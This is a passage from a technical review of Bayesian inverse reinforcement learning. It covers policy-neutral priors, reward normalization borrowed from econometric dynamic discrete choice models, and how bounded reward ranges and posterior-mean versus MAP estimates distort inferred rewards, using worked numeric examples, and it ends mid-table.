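The simulations show how the method behaves, but they don't measure loss under a true reward, so they can't show whether it is right. A method that replays actions will compare well with a benchmark that also replays them. The pull back towards visited cells comes partly from π_min, a setting outside the theory. For the Boltzmann and entropy-regularized experts, the algorithms give every action in an unvisited cell a reward of log π_min, which is about −14 at the value used, 10⁻⁶. A smaller π_min would lower this reward further.

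In practice, the method's advantage is that it needs little data. The observer only has to record which actions the expert takes and, for a stochastic expert, how often. If an optimal expert visits 50 states and each trajectory has at least a 10% chance of reaching any given state among them, 70 trajectories are enough to recover the average reward exactly with 95% probability.

### Equal volumes and equal probabilities

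For an optimal expert, a uniform prior over the new set gives every deterministic policy the same probability. This does not hold for a Boltzmann expert, even though the slices have equal volume. Any exact set of action probabilities has prior probability zero, and the probability of a range of policies depends on both the size of the slices and how closely they are packed.

The effect is large in the stay-or-move world. If staying is the better action in state 1, V(1) is the reward for staying divided by 1−γ, so the limit on V(1) confines that reward to an interval of length 2(1−γ)C1. If moving is better, V(1) is the reward for moving plus γV(2), so the same limit confines the reward for moving to an interval of length 2·C1. In both cases the reward for the worse action can vary over an interval of length C2. At γ = 0.9, moving is therefore the better action in 10/11 of the set, or 91%.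 The figure for the cube is 65% at the same γ, so the replacement, treated as a probability distribution, is further from neutral in this world than the prior it replaces.

If the limits for the Boltzmann expert included the factor k_π, with π now the expert's favourite actions, the figure would be 50%. The range for V would still be symmetric around zero, so the average reward for each policy would stay the same. But the slices would no longer have equal volumes, so in general a user has to choose which kind of equality to keep.

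Even with a single state, where the slices are evenly spaced, there is a further choice of the scale on which the prior should be flat. The new set makes the prior on d flat between −C2 and C2, so it is flat in the log-odds of the two actions rather than in their probabilities. This puts a lot of weight on experts who almost always take the same action. With C2 = 5, there is a 41% prior probability that the expert takes one of the actions more than 95% of the time. With C2 = 13.8, which π_min = 10⁻⁶ requires, the probability is 79%. A prior that is flat in the probability of action 1 would give 10%, and all three priors could be described as favouring no policy.

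The relative weights of the slices matter a great deal in a full posterior from a few noisy demonstrations, because many policies are still plausible and the posterior mixes their slices. Lazzati and Metelli derive their average rewards for an observer who knows the expert's policy exactly in the states the expert visits. If a Boltzmann expert visits every state, only one slice is left, so its relative weight has no effect. The answer then depends on the prior within that slice, specifically on V averaging to zero. When the data are limited, Lazzati and Metelli estimate the policy from the observed action frequencies and use the same formula, so the weights still have no effect.

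Lazzati and Metelli's average reward also avoids an older objection to averaging rewards. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Choi and Kim showed in 2011 that the posterior mean reward can have an optimal policy that is inconsistent with the expert's behaviour, because the average includes rewards that do not explain that behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli average only over rewards that explain a known policy. If several rewards all make a policy optimal, so does their average, whether the rewards are in the cube or the new set. Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with their average reward in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal for the expert's true reward, as long as the model of the expert is correct.

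Lazzati and Metelli work out what happens if the user gives each deterministic policy π its own weight q(π). For an optimal expert, the weights matter only in states that the expert never visits. In such a state, an action's average reward is the total weight of the policies that take it divided by the total weight of all policies, counting only policies that agree with the expert elsewhere. (The printed formula counts the policies that do not take the action, but the proof gives the opposite.) A user who believes that the expert would avoid an action in those states can lower the weight of policies that take it. Equal weights, which give each action an average reward of 1/A, are the special case in which the user has no such belief.

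### Whether policies deserve equal weight

A familiar difficulty with weighting policies equally is that the result depends on what counts as a separate policy. Suppose the designer of the stay-or-move world adds a second button in state 1 that also moves the agent to state 2. The number of deterministic policies rises from four to six, and equal weights lower the prior probability of staying from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the expert has no new place to go. Under the cube with γ near 1, the probability of staying is 1/3 with or without the extra button.

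It is also reasonable for the cube to favour moving. An agent that moves to state 2 can choose between two rewards, while an agent that stays in state 1 has only one. If the rewards are independent and uniform, the best one is more likely to be in state 2, so an observer who believes this should expect the expert to move. Lazzati and Metelli's result is a good reason to doubt that the cube represents ignorance, but it does not show that equal weights do.

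When rewards depend only on states, it may be impossible to give all policies equal weight. In the stay-or-switch example, always switching is optimal only when the two rewards tie, and any prior with a density gives a tie probability zero. This limits the approach, since many IRL methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's original one, use state rewards.

A more basic objection is that the new prior, like any prior that is neutral over policies, has to depend on the environment's transition probabilities and on the model of the expert. What a person wants should not depend on the layout of the room where someone watched them. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's 2011 model, the user specifies a prior over rewards and, separately, a distribution over policies for each reward. Averaging these distributions over the prior on rewards gives the prior over policies. If the user changes how rewards lead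 to policies but wants the prior over policies to stay flat, the prior over rewards has to change too.

The dependence causes trouble when the environment changes, which is when the method is meant to be used. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a set that is neutral in one environment can be biased in another. In the original environment of their example, the agent never leaves its state. State 1 has two actions, with rewards x and y, and state 2 has a single action with reward z. The set is neutral between the two actions. In the new environment, the second action leads to state 2, so with γ near 1 the choice is between earning x forever and earning z forever. If C1 = 1 and C2 = 2, the first action is best in only a third of the set. This happens because the limit on values applies to the best reward in each state. In state 2 the best reward is always z, but in state 1 x is the lower of the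 two rewards in half of the set, so x tends to be lower than z.

Lazzati and Metelli concede that it may seem odd to use a different prior for each environment and each model of the expert. They reply that they use the prior as a "mathematical tool" for choosing a policy and do not assume the expert's reward was drawn from it. This approach is less optimistic than picking an arbitrary reward and less cautious than preparing for the worst one.

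This is a fair answer for someone who needs a single policy and has no other information, but it gives up some of what Bayesian IRL offers. For instance, Brown and Niekum's bound on a policy's loss is useful only if the posterior probabilities represent what the user believes, which they can't if nobody believes the prior. The reply also leaves open what to do with demonstrations from two environments, which would call for two different priors. As a decision rule, the method has to be judged by how well its policies do in new environments. Its neutrality can fail there, and nobody has yet measured its losses there against known rewards.

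### Work since then

Lazzati and Metelli first released the paper in September 2025 and published it in May 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. In the closest follow-up, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write that they adopt "a related idea". They study several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on how far its behaviour is from optimal, and keep only the rewards that satisfy all the limits.

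They take a narrower idea than a policy-neutral prior from Lazzati and Metelli. Their set of rewards always includes useless ones, such as a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. To discourage these, they suggest penalizing rewards under which actions nobody demonstrated are optimal, and they compare this to choosing a reward from the interior of the set, as an average would. They normalize by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which they say removes the ambiguity of scale. They then choose the reward that maximizes the gap in return between the demonstrators and a policy assumed to be much worse.

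Kim and colleagues tested their method in a 20×20 gridworld with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew about only one shortcut. With 20 demonstrators, the optimal policy's loss under the inferred reward was 0.043, compared with 0.550 for a maximum-entropy method. They got this result by maximizing the gap in return, without averaging over rewards, so it supports their way of combining demonstrators but provides little evidence about whether a prior should treat policies equally.

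## The view that a normalization is a claim about the domain

Economists have long estimated rewards from choices. Because different rewards can explain the same choices, they usually set the payoff of one action to a known value, often zero for doing nothing or staying out of a market. This is a claim about the domain, and it can be false. If a firm that stays out of a market does earn nothing, the normalization adds a fact that could not be inferred from behaviour. If not, the other estimated rewards shift to compensate, and some predictions go wrong.

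In dynamic discrete choice, the economists' version of the entropy-regularized model, each action yields the reward r(s,a) plus a random shock that only the agent sees. When the shocks are independent Gumbel draws, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as the Boltzmann likelihood with β = 1. The value of a state is then log Σ exp Q(s,a) rather than the largest Q(s,a), because the agent can take advantage of favourable shocks.

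John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines is the classic application. The state is the mileage x. If the engine is kept, operating the bus costs c(x). Replacing the engine costs φ(x) plus the operating cost c(0) of a new one. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, explain that Rust assumed that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that c(0) = 0. With X possible mileages, the choices leave X numbers undetermined. The constant replacement cost supplies X − 1 restrictions, and c(0) = 0 supplies the last one. The assumptions could be wrong. For instance, replacement costs would vary with mileage if the old engine's resale value did.

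Later studies often set one action's payoff to zero in every state. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that any restrictions that determine the rewards amount to specifying the payoffs of one reference action, so Rust's assumptions are also a baseline constraint.

### The equation that picks one reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) and the paper by van der Laan and colleagues generalize the fixed action to a weighted average. The user chooses weights μ(a|s) that sum to 1 in each state, and a known number g(s), and requires

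Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

Both papers prove that exactly one reward in each equivalence class satisfies this. For the entropy-regularized expert, the derivation takes three steps:

1. The reward log π(a|s) explains the expert's policy π. Its exponentials sum to 1 in every state, so every state has value log 1 = 0, and the agent chooses each action with probability π(a|s).
2. Every other reward in the class is a shaped version of this one: r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ E[c(s')].
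3. Averaging both sides with the weights μ, and setting the result equal to g(s), gives

c(s) = g(s) − Σ_a μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ Σ_a μ(a|s) E[c(s') | s,a]

This is the Bellman equation for the value of following the policy μ when the reward is g(s) − log π(a|s). It has a unique solution c because γ is below 1, and substituting c into step 2 gives the normalized reward. c(s) is also the expert's value of state s, since every state has value zero under the reward log π and shaping adds c(s) to that value.

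The same steps work for the Boltzmann expert, for which the value of the next state is its largest Q*. The starting reward is then (1/β) log(π(a|s) / max_a' π(a'|s)), which also gives every state a value of zero.

If μ puts all its weight on one action a†, the equation becomes

c(s) = g(s) − log π(a†|s) + γ E[c(s') | s,a†]

A state where the expert rarely takes a† gets a higher value, because the expert must have better actions available there. The sum-to-zero constraint is the case where every action has weight 1/A and g = 0. The reference action can also differ between states, as it does in Lazzati and Metelli's average reward for a Boltzmann expert.

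A user who knows the value of a whole policy can use that value instead. Requiring the policy μ to have value h(s) is the same as setting g(s) to h(s) minus the discounted expected value of h in the next state under μ. In medicine, for example, μ could be standard care and h could come from records of patient outcomes.

The choice of μ also affects how much data the method needs. Normalizing on a fixed action a† requires a good estimate of log π(a†|s), which is difficult to get if the expert rarely takes a†. In the experiments in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, the general method was more stable than DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method for fixed actions, when the reference action was rare or there were many actions.

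The equation takes the discount factor γ as given, which is a further claim about the domain. Magnac and Thesmar showed that choices alone cannot separate the discount factor from the payoffs, as *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts.

### A two-state example

Suppose γ = 0.9 and β = 1. In state A, action x moves the agent to state B, where it stays forever, and action y keeps it in A. A Boltzmann expert in A takes each action half the time.

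A reward of zero everywhere explains this. Another user might claim that y earns 0 in A and that B earns 0.1 per step. The equation then gives c(B) = 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 and c(A) = 0, so x must earn 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9. Taking x loses 0.9 now but leads to a state worth 1 at the next step, or 0.9 after discounting. The expert is again indifferent between x and y, so no number of demonstrations could favour either reward.

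If the actions are swapped, so that y leads to B and x stays in A, the zero reward still implies indifference. Under the alternative, y is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Taking x gives a reward of −0.9 and leaves the agent in A, where it can take y next, so x is worth −0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.09. The difference is 0.99, and the agent takes y with probability 0.73.

Other baselines give other predictions:

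| Baseline | Reward of x | Reward of y | Reward in B | Probability of y before the swap | Probability of y after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y earns 0, B earns 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| y earns 0, B earns 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 73% |
| x and y sum to 0, B earns 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 50% | 54% |
| y earns 0, B earns −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 50% | 0.005% |

The last row is extreme because x earns 0.9 and, after the swap, leaves the agent in A, where it can earn 0.9 again. Staying there forever is worth 9, whereas y is worth −0.9. A change of 0.2 in the assumed reward of B moves the prediction from 73% to almost zero.

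The original behaviour determines little, as the algebra shows. Indifference requires r(x) = 10 r(y) − 9 r(B) before the swap and r(x) = 0.1 r(y) + 0.9 r(B) after it. Both equations hold only if all three rewards are equal.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this kind of move, for example from a closed test track to city streets, in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They note that the reward to transfer is defined only after someone fixes μ and g. They prove bounds on the value the new policy loses through estimation error and test their method in a sepsis simulator. The bounds measure loss under the normalized reward. If g is wrong, more data will bring the estimate closer to the wrong reward.

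### Which predictions survive a wrong baseline

Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives a general test: a prediction is free of the normalization only if it is the same for every member of an equivalence class. In IRL, a prediction about behaviour in a changed problem is therefore safe if the shaping term that separates two members of a class is still a shaping term in the new problem. Several changes pass:

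- **Removing an action.** The rewards of the remaining actions still differ by the same shaping term.
- **Adding known amounts to rewards.** The amounts are the same for both rewards, so they cancel from the difference.
- **Multiplying every reward by the same number λ.** The difference becomes shaping by λc.

The difference in value between two policies also does not depend on the normalization if the environment and γ stay the same. Van der Laan and colleagues conclude that a user can compare policies using log π as the reward, without choosing a baseline.

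Predicted behavior usually depends on the normalization when the transition probabilities or γ change, because the shaping term depends on both. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) proves this for firms that enter and leave markets. *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models* (Norets and Tang, 2014) proves it for changed transitions in models with two actions.

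Multiplying the reward of only one action also fails, because it rescales the shaping term for that action but not for the others. This affects Rust's forecast of how often the operator would replace engines at different replacement costs. If an engine's price rises by a known number of dollars, the forecast doesn't require knowing the original replacement cost. If higher wages raise the whole replacement cost by 10%, the forecast depends on the level of that cost, which comes from Rust's restrictions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that, among changes that are linear in the rewards, only three kinds are safe for all transition probabilities: adding known amounts, multiplying every reward by the same number, and adding the same number to every reward.

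A new action is safe only in special cases, such as when its reward and transition probabilities are weighted averages of those of the existing actions, with the same weights for both.

Predicting how much better off the agent will be requires stronger conditions than predicting its behaviour. If every reward doubles, all members of a class predict the same new behaviour. But the agent's value rises from V to 2V under one reward and from V + c to 2V + 2c under a shaped version of it, so the predicted gain differs by c.

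Percentages cause a similar problem, because a percentage change in an agent's value depends on where the normalization puts zero. Gao compares this to a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin.

Even adding a known amount can fail when several agents interact. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that other players' choices affect a player much as transition probabilities do. A subsidy changes how competitors behave, so each firm in effect faces a new environment.

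### How large the errors can be

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki examine three quantities that economists often cannot separate: the cost of entering a market, the fixed cost of staying in it, and the scrap value a firm recovers when it leaves. Firms' choices determine only two combinations of them. Most studies set the scrap value to zero, so their estimated entry cost is the true entry cost minus the scrap value. Others set the fixed cost to zero, so their estimated entry cost includes the discounted fixed costs of staying in the market forever.

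Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated market in which the discount factor is 0.95. The true entry cost is 9, the scrap value is 10 and the fixed cost is 5.5. A firm starts earning profits and paying fixed costs one period after it enters. If the researcher sets the scrap value to zero, the estimated entry cost is 9 − 0.95 × 10 = −0.5. If the researcher sets the fixed cost to zero, the estimate is 9 + 0.95 × 5.5/0.05 = 113.5. Both models fit the firms' choices perfectly.

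They then introduced two entry subsidies, one of 0.9 and one of 10% of the entry cost. The true effects are identical, because the true entry cost is 9 and 10% of that is 0.9. The table shows the probability that a firm enters when demand is low, which was 73.0% before the subsidies.

| Model | Entry cost | Entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | Entry with a 10% subsidy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True values | 9 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
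| Scrap value set to zero | −0.5 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 113.5 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

Every model predicts the effect of the 0.9 subsidy exactly. The 10% subsidy becomes a small tax when the estimated entry cost is negative, and a payment of 11.35 when the estimate is 113.5. The predicted gain in the value of a firm outside the market is −0.3 in the first case and 89.8 in the second, compared with a true gain of 5.5.

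Aguirregabiria and Suzuki instead simulate a change in the environment, a 10% fall in average land prices, for firms that must own land to operate. At any given price, firms should become less likely to enter, because they expect cheaper land later, and less likely to stay, because they expect the resale value of their land to fall. A model with the scrap value set to zero predicts the opposite at every price. At the original average price, it predicts that the probability of entry will rise from 5.3% to 7.3% and the probability of staying from 95.7% to 96.9%.

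Averaged over all prices, entry does increase, because land is cheap more often. The true rate rises from 7.1% to 10.4%, but the model predicts 15.1%. The model gets the direction right but predicts more than twice the true increase.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested a baseline on data about US farmland, from 515 counties for 2010 to 2013 and 132 counties for 2008 to 2013. Each year, the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops. An earlier study by Scott had set the switching cost of not planting to zero, whatever the field's recent history. Kalouptsidi and colleagues replaced this restriction with data on land sales, which they treated as a measure of a field's value to its owner. They statistically rejected the zero baseline.

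The choice of baseline changed the estimated effect of a fallow year on planting costs. With the zero baseline, planting cost an average of $722 per acre on a field that had crops the year before and $2,584 after a year without crops. With the land prices, the costs were $1,229 and $1,119, so a fallow year slightly reduced the cost, which is more plausible.

Both models predicted the same long-run response to crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57, because this prediction uses only a part of the reward that the choices determine. They disagreed about a policy resembling a fertilizer tax, which raises the cost of replanting by 10% of the benefit of a fallow year. The model with the zero baseline predicted a 32% increase in cropland, and the model with land prices predicted a 16% decrease. (The printed formula for the tax has the opposite sign from this description, but with either sign the average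 estimates move replanting costs in opposite directions in the two models.) The land-price model depends on its own assumptions about the land market, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the baseline matters than that the 16% is right.

Norets and Tang's results on Rust's bus model are more reassuring, though they concern a different assumption. Norets and Tang use Bayesian inference without assuming a particular distribution for the shocks, so a whole set of payoffs is consistent with the choices. Assuming a distribution considerably changed the estimated payoffs, but in most states it could have little effect on predicted choices in a changed problem. Uncertainty about rewards therefore does not always make predictions of behaviour uncertain, but the two-state example shows that it can, so a user has to check the particular prediction.

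### When nobody knows the baseline

One objection is that users often have no reliable baseline to claim. Kalouptsidi and colleagues write that data on entry costs and scrap values are extremely rare and that there is little guidance on what values to assume. Where data exist, they can contradict the usual assumption. In bulk shipping, prices for new and demolished ships showed that both vary dramatically with market conditions, so neither is always zero.

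One reply is to ask only questions that do not need a baseline. This is enough for comparing policies in the original environment, removing an option or adding a known subsidy, but not for moving a reward from a simulator to the real world.

Another option is to collect a different kind of data. If records show the rewards that people received under some policy, the average reward in each state can serve as g(s), with that policy as μ. Land prices played a similar role in the farming study, and Aguirregabiria and Suzuki suggest using the prices at which firms are sold. Each source requires its own assumptions. For example, a researcher can infer a firm's value from its sale price only if they know how much bargaining power the seller had.

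Knowledge about what does not affect the reward can also help. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki give the example of local school quality, which may raise expected land prices without changing a shop's fixed costs. It may affect the shop's entry cost or its scrap value, but not both. Markets with different school quality then have different transition probabilities but share enough of the reward to determine the three quantities up to a constant. This works like the second environment in Cao and colleagues' result. Knowing the quantities up to a constant is enough to predict the effect of new land prices, but not of a new discount factor.

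Some changes in the environment are safe if the uncertain part of the reward does not depend on what changes. Kalouptsidi and colleagues made high, medium and low demand equally likely in every period of their simulated market. Entry at low demand rose from 73.0% to 87.0% under the true model and under both baselines. The researcher already knew how profits depended on demand, and the unknown costs depended only on whether the firm had been active. The conclusion relies on that assumption about the costs.

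Users who can defend only a range for the baseline can report a range of predictions. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues take this approach in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* because the data determine exact answers to only a narrow set of questions. In the two-state example, suppose that y earns 0 and the reward of B lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The probability of y after the swap could then be anything from 0.005% to 73%, which is nearly useless. But if the user knows that B earns at least 0, the probability is at least 50%, which may be enough to make a decision.

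Trying several baselines also takes little computation. Once the user has one reward that explains the behaviour, switching to another baseline only requires solving the equation for c again. If the prediction barely changes across all the plausible baselines, the user does not need to know which is correct.

In Bayesian IRL, the user can put a prior on g(s) instead of fixing it. If the two rewards in the example are equally probable, the predicted probability of y after the swap is the average of 50% and 73%, or about 62%. More demonstrations from the original environment would not change this figure, but choices observed after the swap would.

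## What a bounded reward range does to the posterior

A box constraint rules out rewards with magnitude above Rmax, which also limits how strongly the expert can prefer one action to another. If the true preference is stronger than this limit, the posterior concentrates narrowly around a wrong value.

### The original priors

Ramachandran and Amir suggested four priors in 2007, all of which treat the rewards of different states as independent:

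- a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax, for users with no other information
- a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero, for problems where most states have negligible rewards
- a Beta prior between 0 and Rmax with peaks at both ends, for planning problems in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) tested the uniform prior on random Markov decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and true rewards drawn from Gaussian distributions. One simulated expert had learned a policy that was close to optimal, and another planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. In both cases, Bayesian IRL recovered rewards closer to the true ones than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell did, and its policies lost less value relative to the optimal policy.

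Another test used adventure games, in which an agent collects treasure in a dungeon and avoids guards and traps. States that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, tend to have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir encoded this with an Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s') − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. J controls how strongly neighbouring rewards depend on each other, and H shifts all rewards up or down. The Ising prior gave significantly better reward estimates than the uniform and Gaussian priors. With the signs as printed, neighbours have similar rewards only if J is negative. The density then grows without limit as the rewards grow together, so this prior also needs a bounded reward range.

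These experiments are good evidence for the method but provide little evidence about the effect of the bounded reward range. Ramachandran and Amir reported no comparison of different values of Rmax. They also measured the distance to the true reward, which depends partly on the reward's position within its equivalence class. A prior that suits the dungeon can reduce that part of the distance even if the method learns nothing more from the demonstrations.

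### A preference too strong for the box

In the two-action example, let β = 1 and let r1 and r2 be independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The induced prior on d = r1 − r2 is triangular, with density (2 − |d|)/4, and peaks at d = 0, where the expert is indifferent. The prior probability that |d| is below 1 is 75%, and in that case the expert takes the better action less than about 73% of the time. Within these reward bounds, no expert can take the better action more than 88.1% of the time.

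Suppose the expert takes action 1 in 95 of 100 trials. Without the bound, the best estimate of the reward difference d is log(95/5) = 2.94, with a standard error of 0.46. With the bound, the posterior is proportional to (2 − d) times the likelihood and stops at d = 2. Its mean is 1.80 and its standard deviation is 0.12. The bound lowers the estimate by about 2.5 standard errors and shrinks the error bar to about a quarter of its size.

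The error bar is small because the data favor values of d above 2, which the reward bounds rule out, so the posterior is concentrated just below 2. More data makes the problem worse. If the expert takes action 1 in 950 of 1,000 trials, the posterior mean is 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

The box also makes the individual rewards look well determined. At d = 1.8, r1 must lie between 0.8 and 1, because any other value would put r1 or r2 outside the box. The standard deviation of the average m = (r1 + r2)/2 therefore falls from 0.41 before the 100 trials to 0.07 after them, and the posterior for r1 is 0.90 ± 0.09. Choices provide no direct evidence about m, so this precision comes from the shape of the box.

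A larger Rmax solves one problem and creates another, as the table shows for the same 95 choices out of 100.

| Rmax | Highest possible probability of action 1 | Posterior for d | Standard deviation of r1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88.1% | 1.80 ± 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 2.82 ± 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 3.01 ± 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 3.03 ± 0.48 | 4.90 |

Once the reward range is wide enough, it hardly affects the posterior for d, whose mean is slightly above 2.94 because the likelihood is skewed. But the error bar on r1 then grows in proportion to Rmax, and more demonstrations would barely reduce it. That error bar therefore mostly reflects the user's choice of Rmax rather than the uncertainty left by the data.

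A Gaussian prior puts no hard limit on d. If each reward has the same prior variance as in the box with Rmax = 1, the posterior for d is 2.41 ± 0.33 after 100 trials and 2.87 ± 0.14 after 1,000. This prior also pulls the estimate towards zero, but enough data can overcome that pull.

Statisticians give similar advice about other models. *Computational and statistical issues with uniform interval priors* (2017) calls uniform priors on an interval an "anti-pattern". *Special-case distribution issues*, a page in the manual for the Bayesian statistics program Stan, recommends soft constraints unless the limits are logical or physical, noting that people are rarely sure a parameter lies within a particular range. For example, it suggests replacing a uniform prior between 0 and 1 with a normal prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5.

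### How discounting and noise change the limit

A bounded reward range allows stronger preferences between actions when their effects last. Ramachandran and Amir note that Q* lies between −Rmax/(1−γ) and Rmax/(1−γ). Two action values can therefore differ by at most 2Rmax/(1−γ), which is 20 if Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.9.

The limit is much tighter for mistakes that the agent can undo. If it can return to the same state k steps after taking a worse action, the mistake costs at most

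2Rmax (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

The limit exists because the agent can lose at most k steps of reward before it is back where it started. In the two-action example, k = 1 and the limit is 2. In a gridworld where one step back cancels a wrong step, k = 2 and the limit is 3.8 at γ = 0.9. With β = 1, the odds in favour of the right step in that gridworld cannot exceed 45 to 1, however much the expert wants to reach its goal.

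Even where the values of two actions can differ by as much as 20, a uniform prior over the bounded rewards can make large differences very improbable. Suppose the two actions lead to separate paths that visit a new state at every step. The difference between their values is a discounted sum of many independent rewards, which tend to cancel, so its prior standard deviation is only about 1.9. If each action instead leads to a single state where the agent stays forever, the standard deviation is about 8.2. The same prior implies weak or strong preferences depending on the layout of the environment. This is related to the unequal volumes that Lazzati and Metelli found across policies.

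The inverse temperature β matters as much as Rmax. The likelihood depends only on βQ*, so only the product of β and Rmax affects which behaviour the prior allows. A box with Rmax = 5 and β = 1 makes the same predictions as one with Rmax = 1 and β = 5, and the posteriors differ only in units. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, argue more generally that a prior's meaning can depend on the model of the data. In Bayesian IRL, "rewards between −1 and 1" does not fully describe a prior until the user gives β. For instance, Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their sampler is fast assumes that Rmax shrinks as the number of states grows, so at fixed β the prior allows only nearly random experts in large problems.

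### Which reward the posterior mean picks

Since behaviour cannot locate the reward within its equivalence class, the prior decides where the posterior mean ends up. Suppose a state has three actions that all lead back to it, and the demonstrations show that their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0 plus an unknown constant. Three priors give three different averages:

- The box allows the constant to vary until the highest or lowest reward hits a limit. On average these two rewards are equally far from zero, which gives (0.5, 0.3, −0.5).
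- Independent Gaussian priors centred on zero make the average of the three rewards zero, which gives (0.4, 0.2, −0.6).
- Lazzati and Metelli's prior gives the best action a reward of zero, so the result is (0, −0.2, −1).

With several states, independent Gaussian priors of equal variance give the member of the class with the smallest sum of squared rewards. The box prior gives the centre of the slice, which has no formula that simple.

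These differences can also change which of two unconnected rooms an agent stays in. Suppose each room has three actions, and the demonstrations show rewards of (1, 1, 0) in room X and (0.8, 0, 0) in room Y, up to an unknown constant for each room. Under the box prior, the best action has a mean reward of 0.5 in X and 0.4 in Y, so the agent stays in X. Under the Gaussian prior, the means are 0.33 in X and 0.53 in Y, so it stays in Y.

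### Choi and Kim's counterexample

The best-known objection to the posterior mean is that it can contradict the demonstrations. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) recommends the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate instead. This is the single reward with the highest posterior density, so it does not average in rewards that fail to explain the behaviour.

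Their example has five states in a row, s1 to s5, and γ = 0.9. Action a1 moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and action a2 always moves it to s1. The true rewards are 0.1 in s1, 1 in s5 and 0 in between, so a1 is the best action everywhere. The observer sees the expert take a1 in every state, knows that the three middle rewards are 0, and has to infer the other two. The priors on these two rewards are Gaussians with variance 1, centred on the true values, but both rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

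The optimal policy for the posterior mean takes a2 in s1, which contradicts the demonstrations. With a uniform prior, it takes a2 in s2 as well. The MAP estimate gives the correct policy in both cases.

Choi and Kim stress that the posterior mean fails even though the prior mean equals the true reward, but the two are equal only before they limit the rewards to between 0 and 1. Truncating the Gaussians moves their means from 0.1 and 1 to about 0.47 and 0.54. If the agent stays put when it would otherwise move past an end of the row, a1 is the best action in s1 only when the reward of s5 is at least 3.9 times that of s1. The original prior means meet this condition with a ratio of 10, but the truncated means don't, because their ratio is about 1.15.

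Without the limits, the contradiction would disappear. Raising the reward of s5 or lowering that of s1 makes a1 more attractive in every state, because a2 always leads to s1, the state farthest from s5. Seeing the expert take a1 can therefore only raise the mean for s5 and lower the mean for s1. If these means started at 1 and 0.1, a1 would remain optimal in every state under the posterior mean, for any β and any number of such demonstrations.

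The MAP estimate avoids this problem because the limits don't move the peak of the prior, which lies on the edge of the allowed square. *Interval constraints affect posterior means*, a post on Stan's forum, likewise explains that an interval around the maximum likelihood estimate leaves that estimate unchanged but can change a Bayesian posterior. Choi and Kim's example therefore shows how much limits can distort a posterior mean, but it is weaker evidence against posterior means in general.

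The demonstrations in the example are also fairly uninformative about s1. Under the true reward, a1 beats a2 there by only 0.11. Even with β = 10, a Boltzmann expert would take a2 about a quarter of the time, so the posterior can reasonably include rewards under which the one observed choice of a1 was a mistake. If the observer assumes a perfect expert, the only rewards left are those that make every observed choice optimal, and their average does too.

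*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) restricts a Gaussian prior to the region that the demonstrations allow. The MAP estimate can fail here. If the prior is centred on zero and ties count as optimal, the most probable reward is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

### The mean or the most probable reward

The main argument for the posterior mean is Ramachandran and Amir's theorem that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimizes the expected loss. If the prior and the likelihood are right, no policy based on the MAP estimate can do better on average. They also point out that the mean minimizes the expected squared error of the reward, and that the MAP estimate represents a posterior with several peaks poorly.

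The MAP estimate has further problems under a uniform prior on a box. With 95 choices out of 100 and Rmax = 1, it is the corner (1, −1), where d = 2. With Rmax = 5, every reward pair in the box with d = 2.94 maximizes the posterior density, so the estimate depends on where the search algorithm starts. Changing variables can also move the peak. For Rmax = 1, the posterior density of d alone peaks at 1.88 instead of 2.

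Choi and Kim's experiments support the MAP estimate more than these arguments suggest. In gridworlds with 576 or 1,024 cells, they drew the weights of a linear reward from a Gaussian with variance 0.1 and gave each method 10 trajectories of 50 steps. Both estimates used the same prior and likelihood, and the table shows averages over 10 data sets.

| Prior | Weights | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Value lost, mean | Value lost, MAP |
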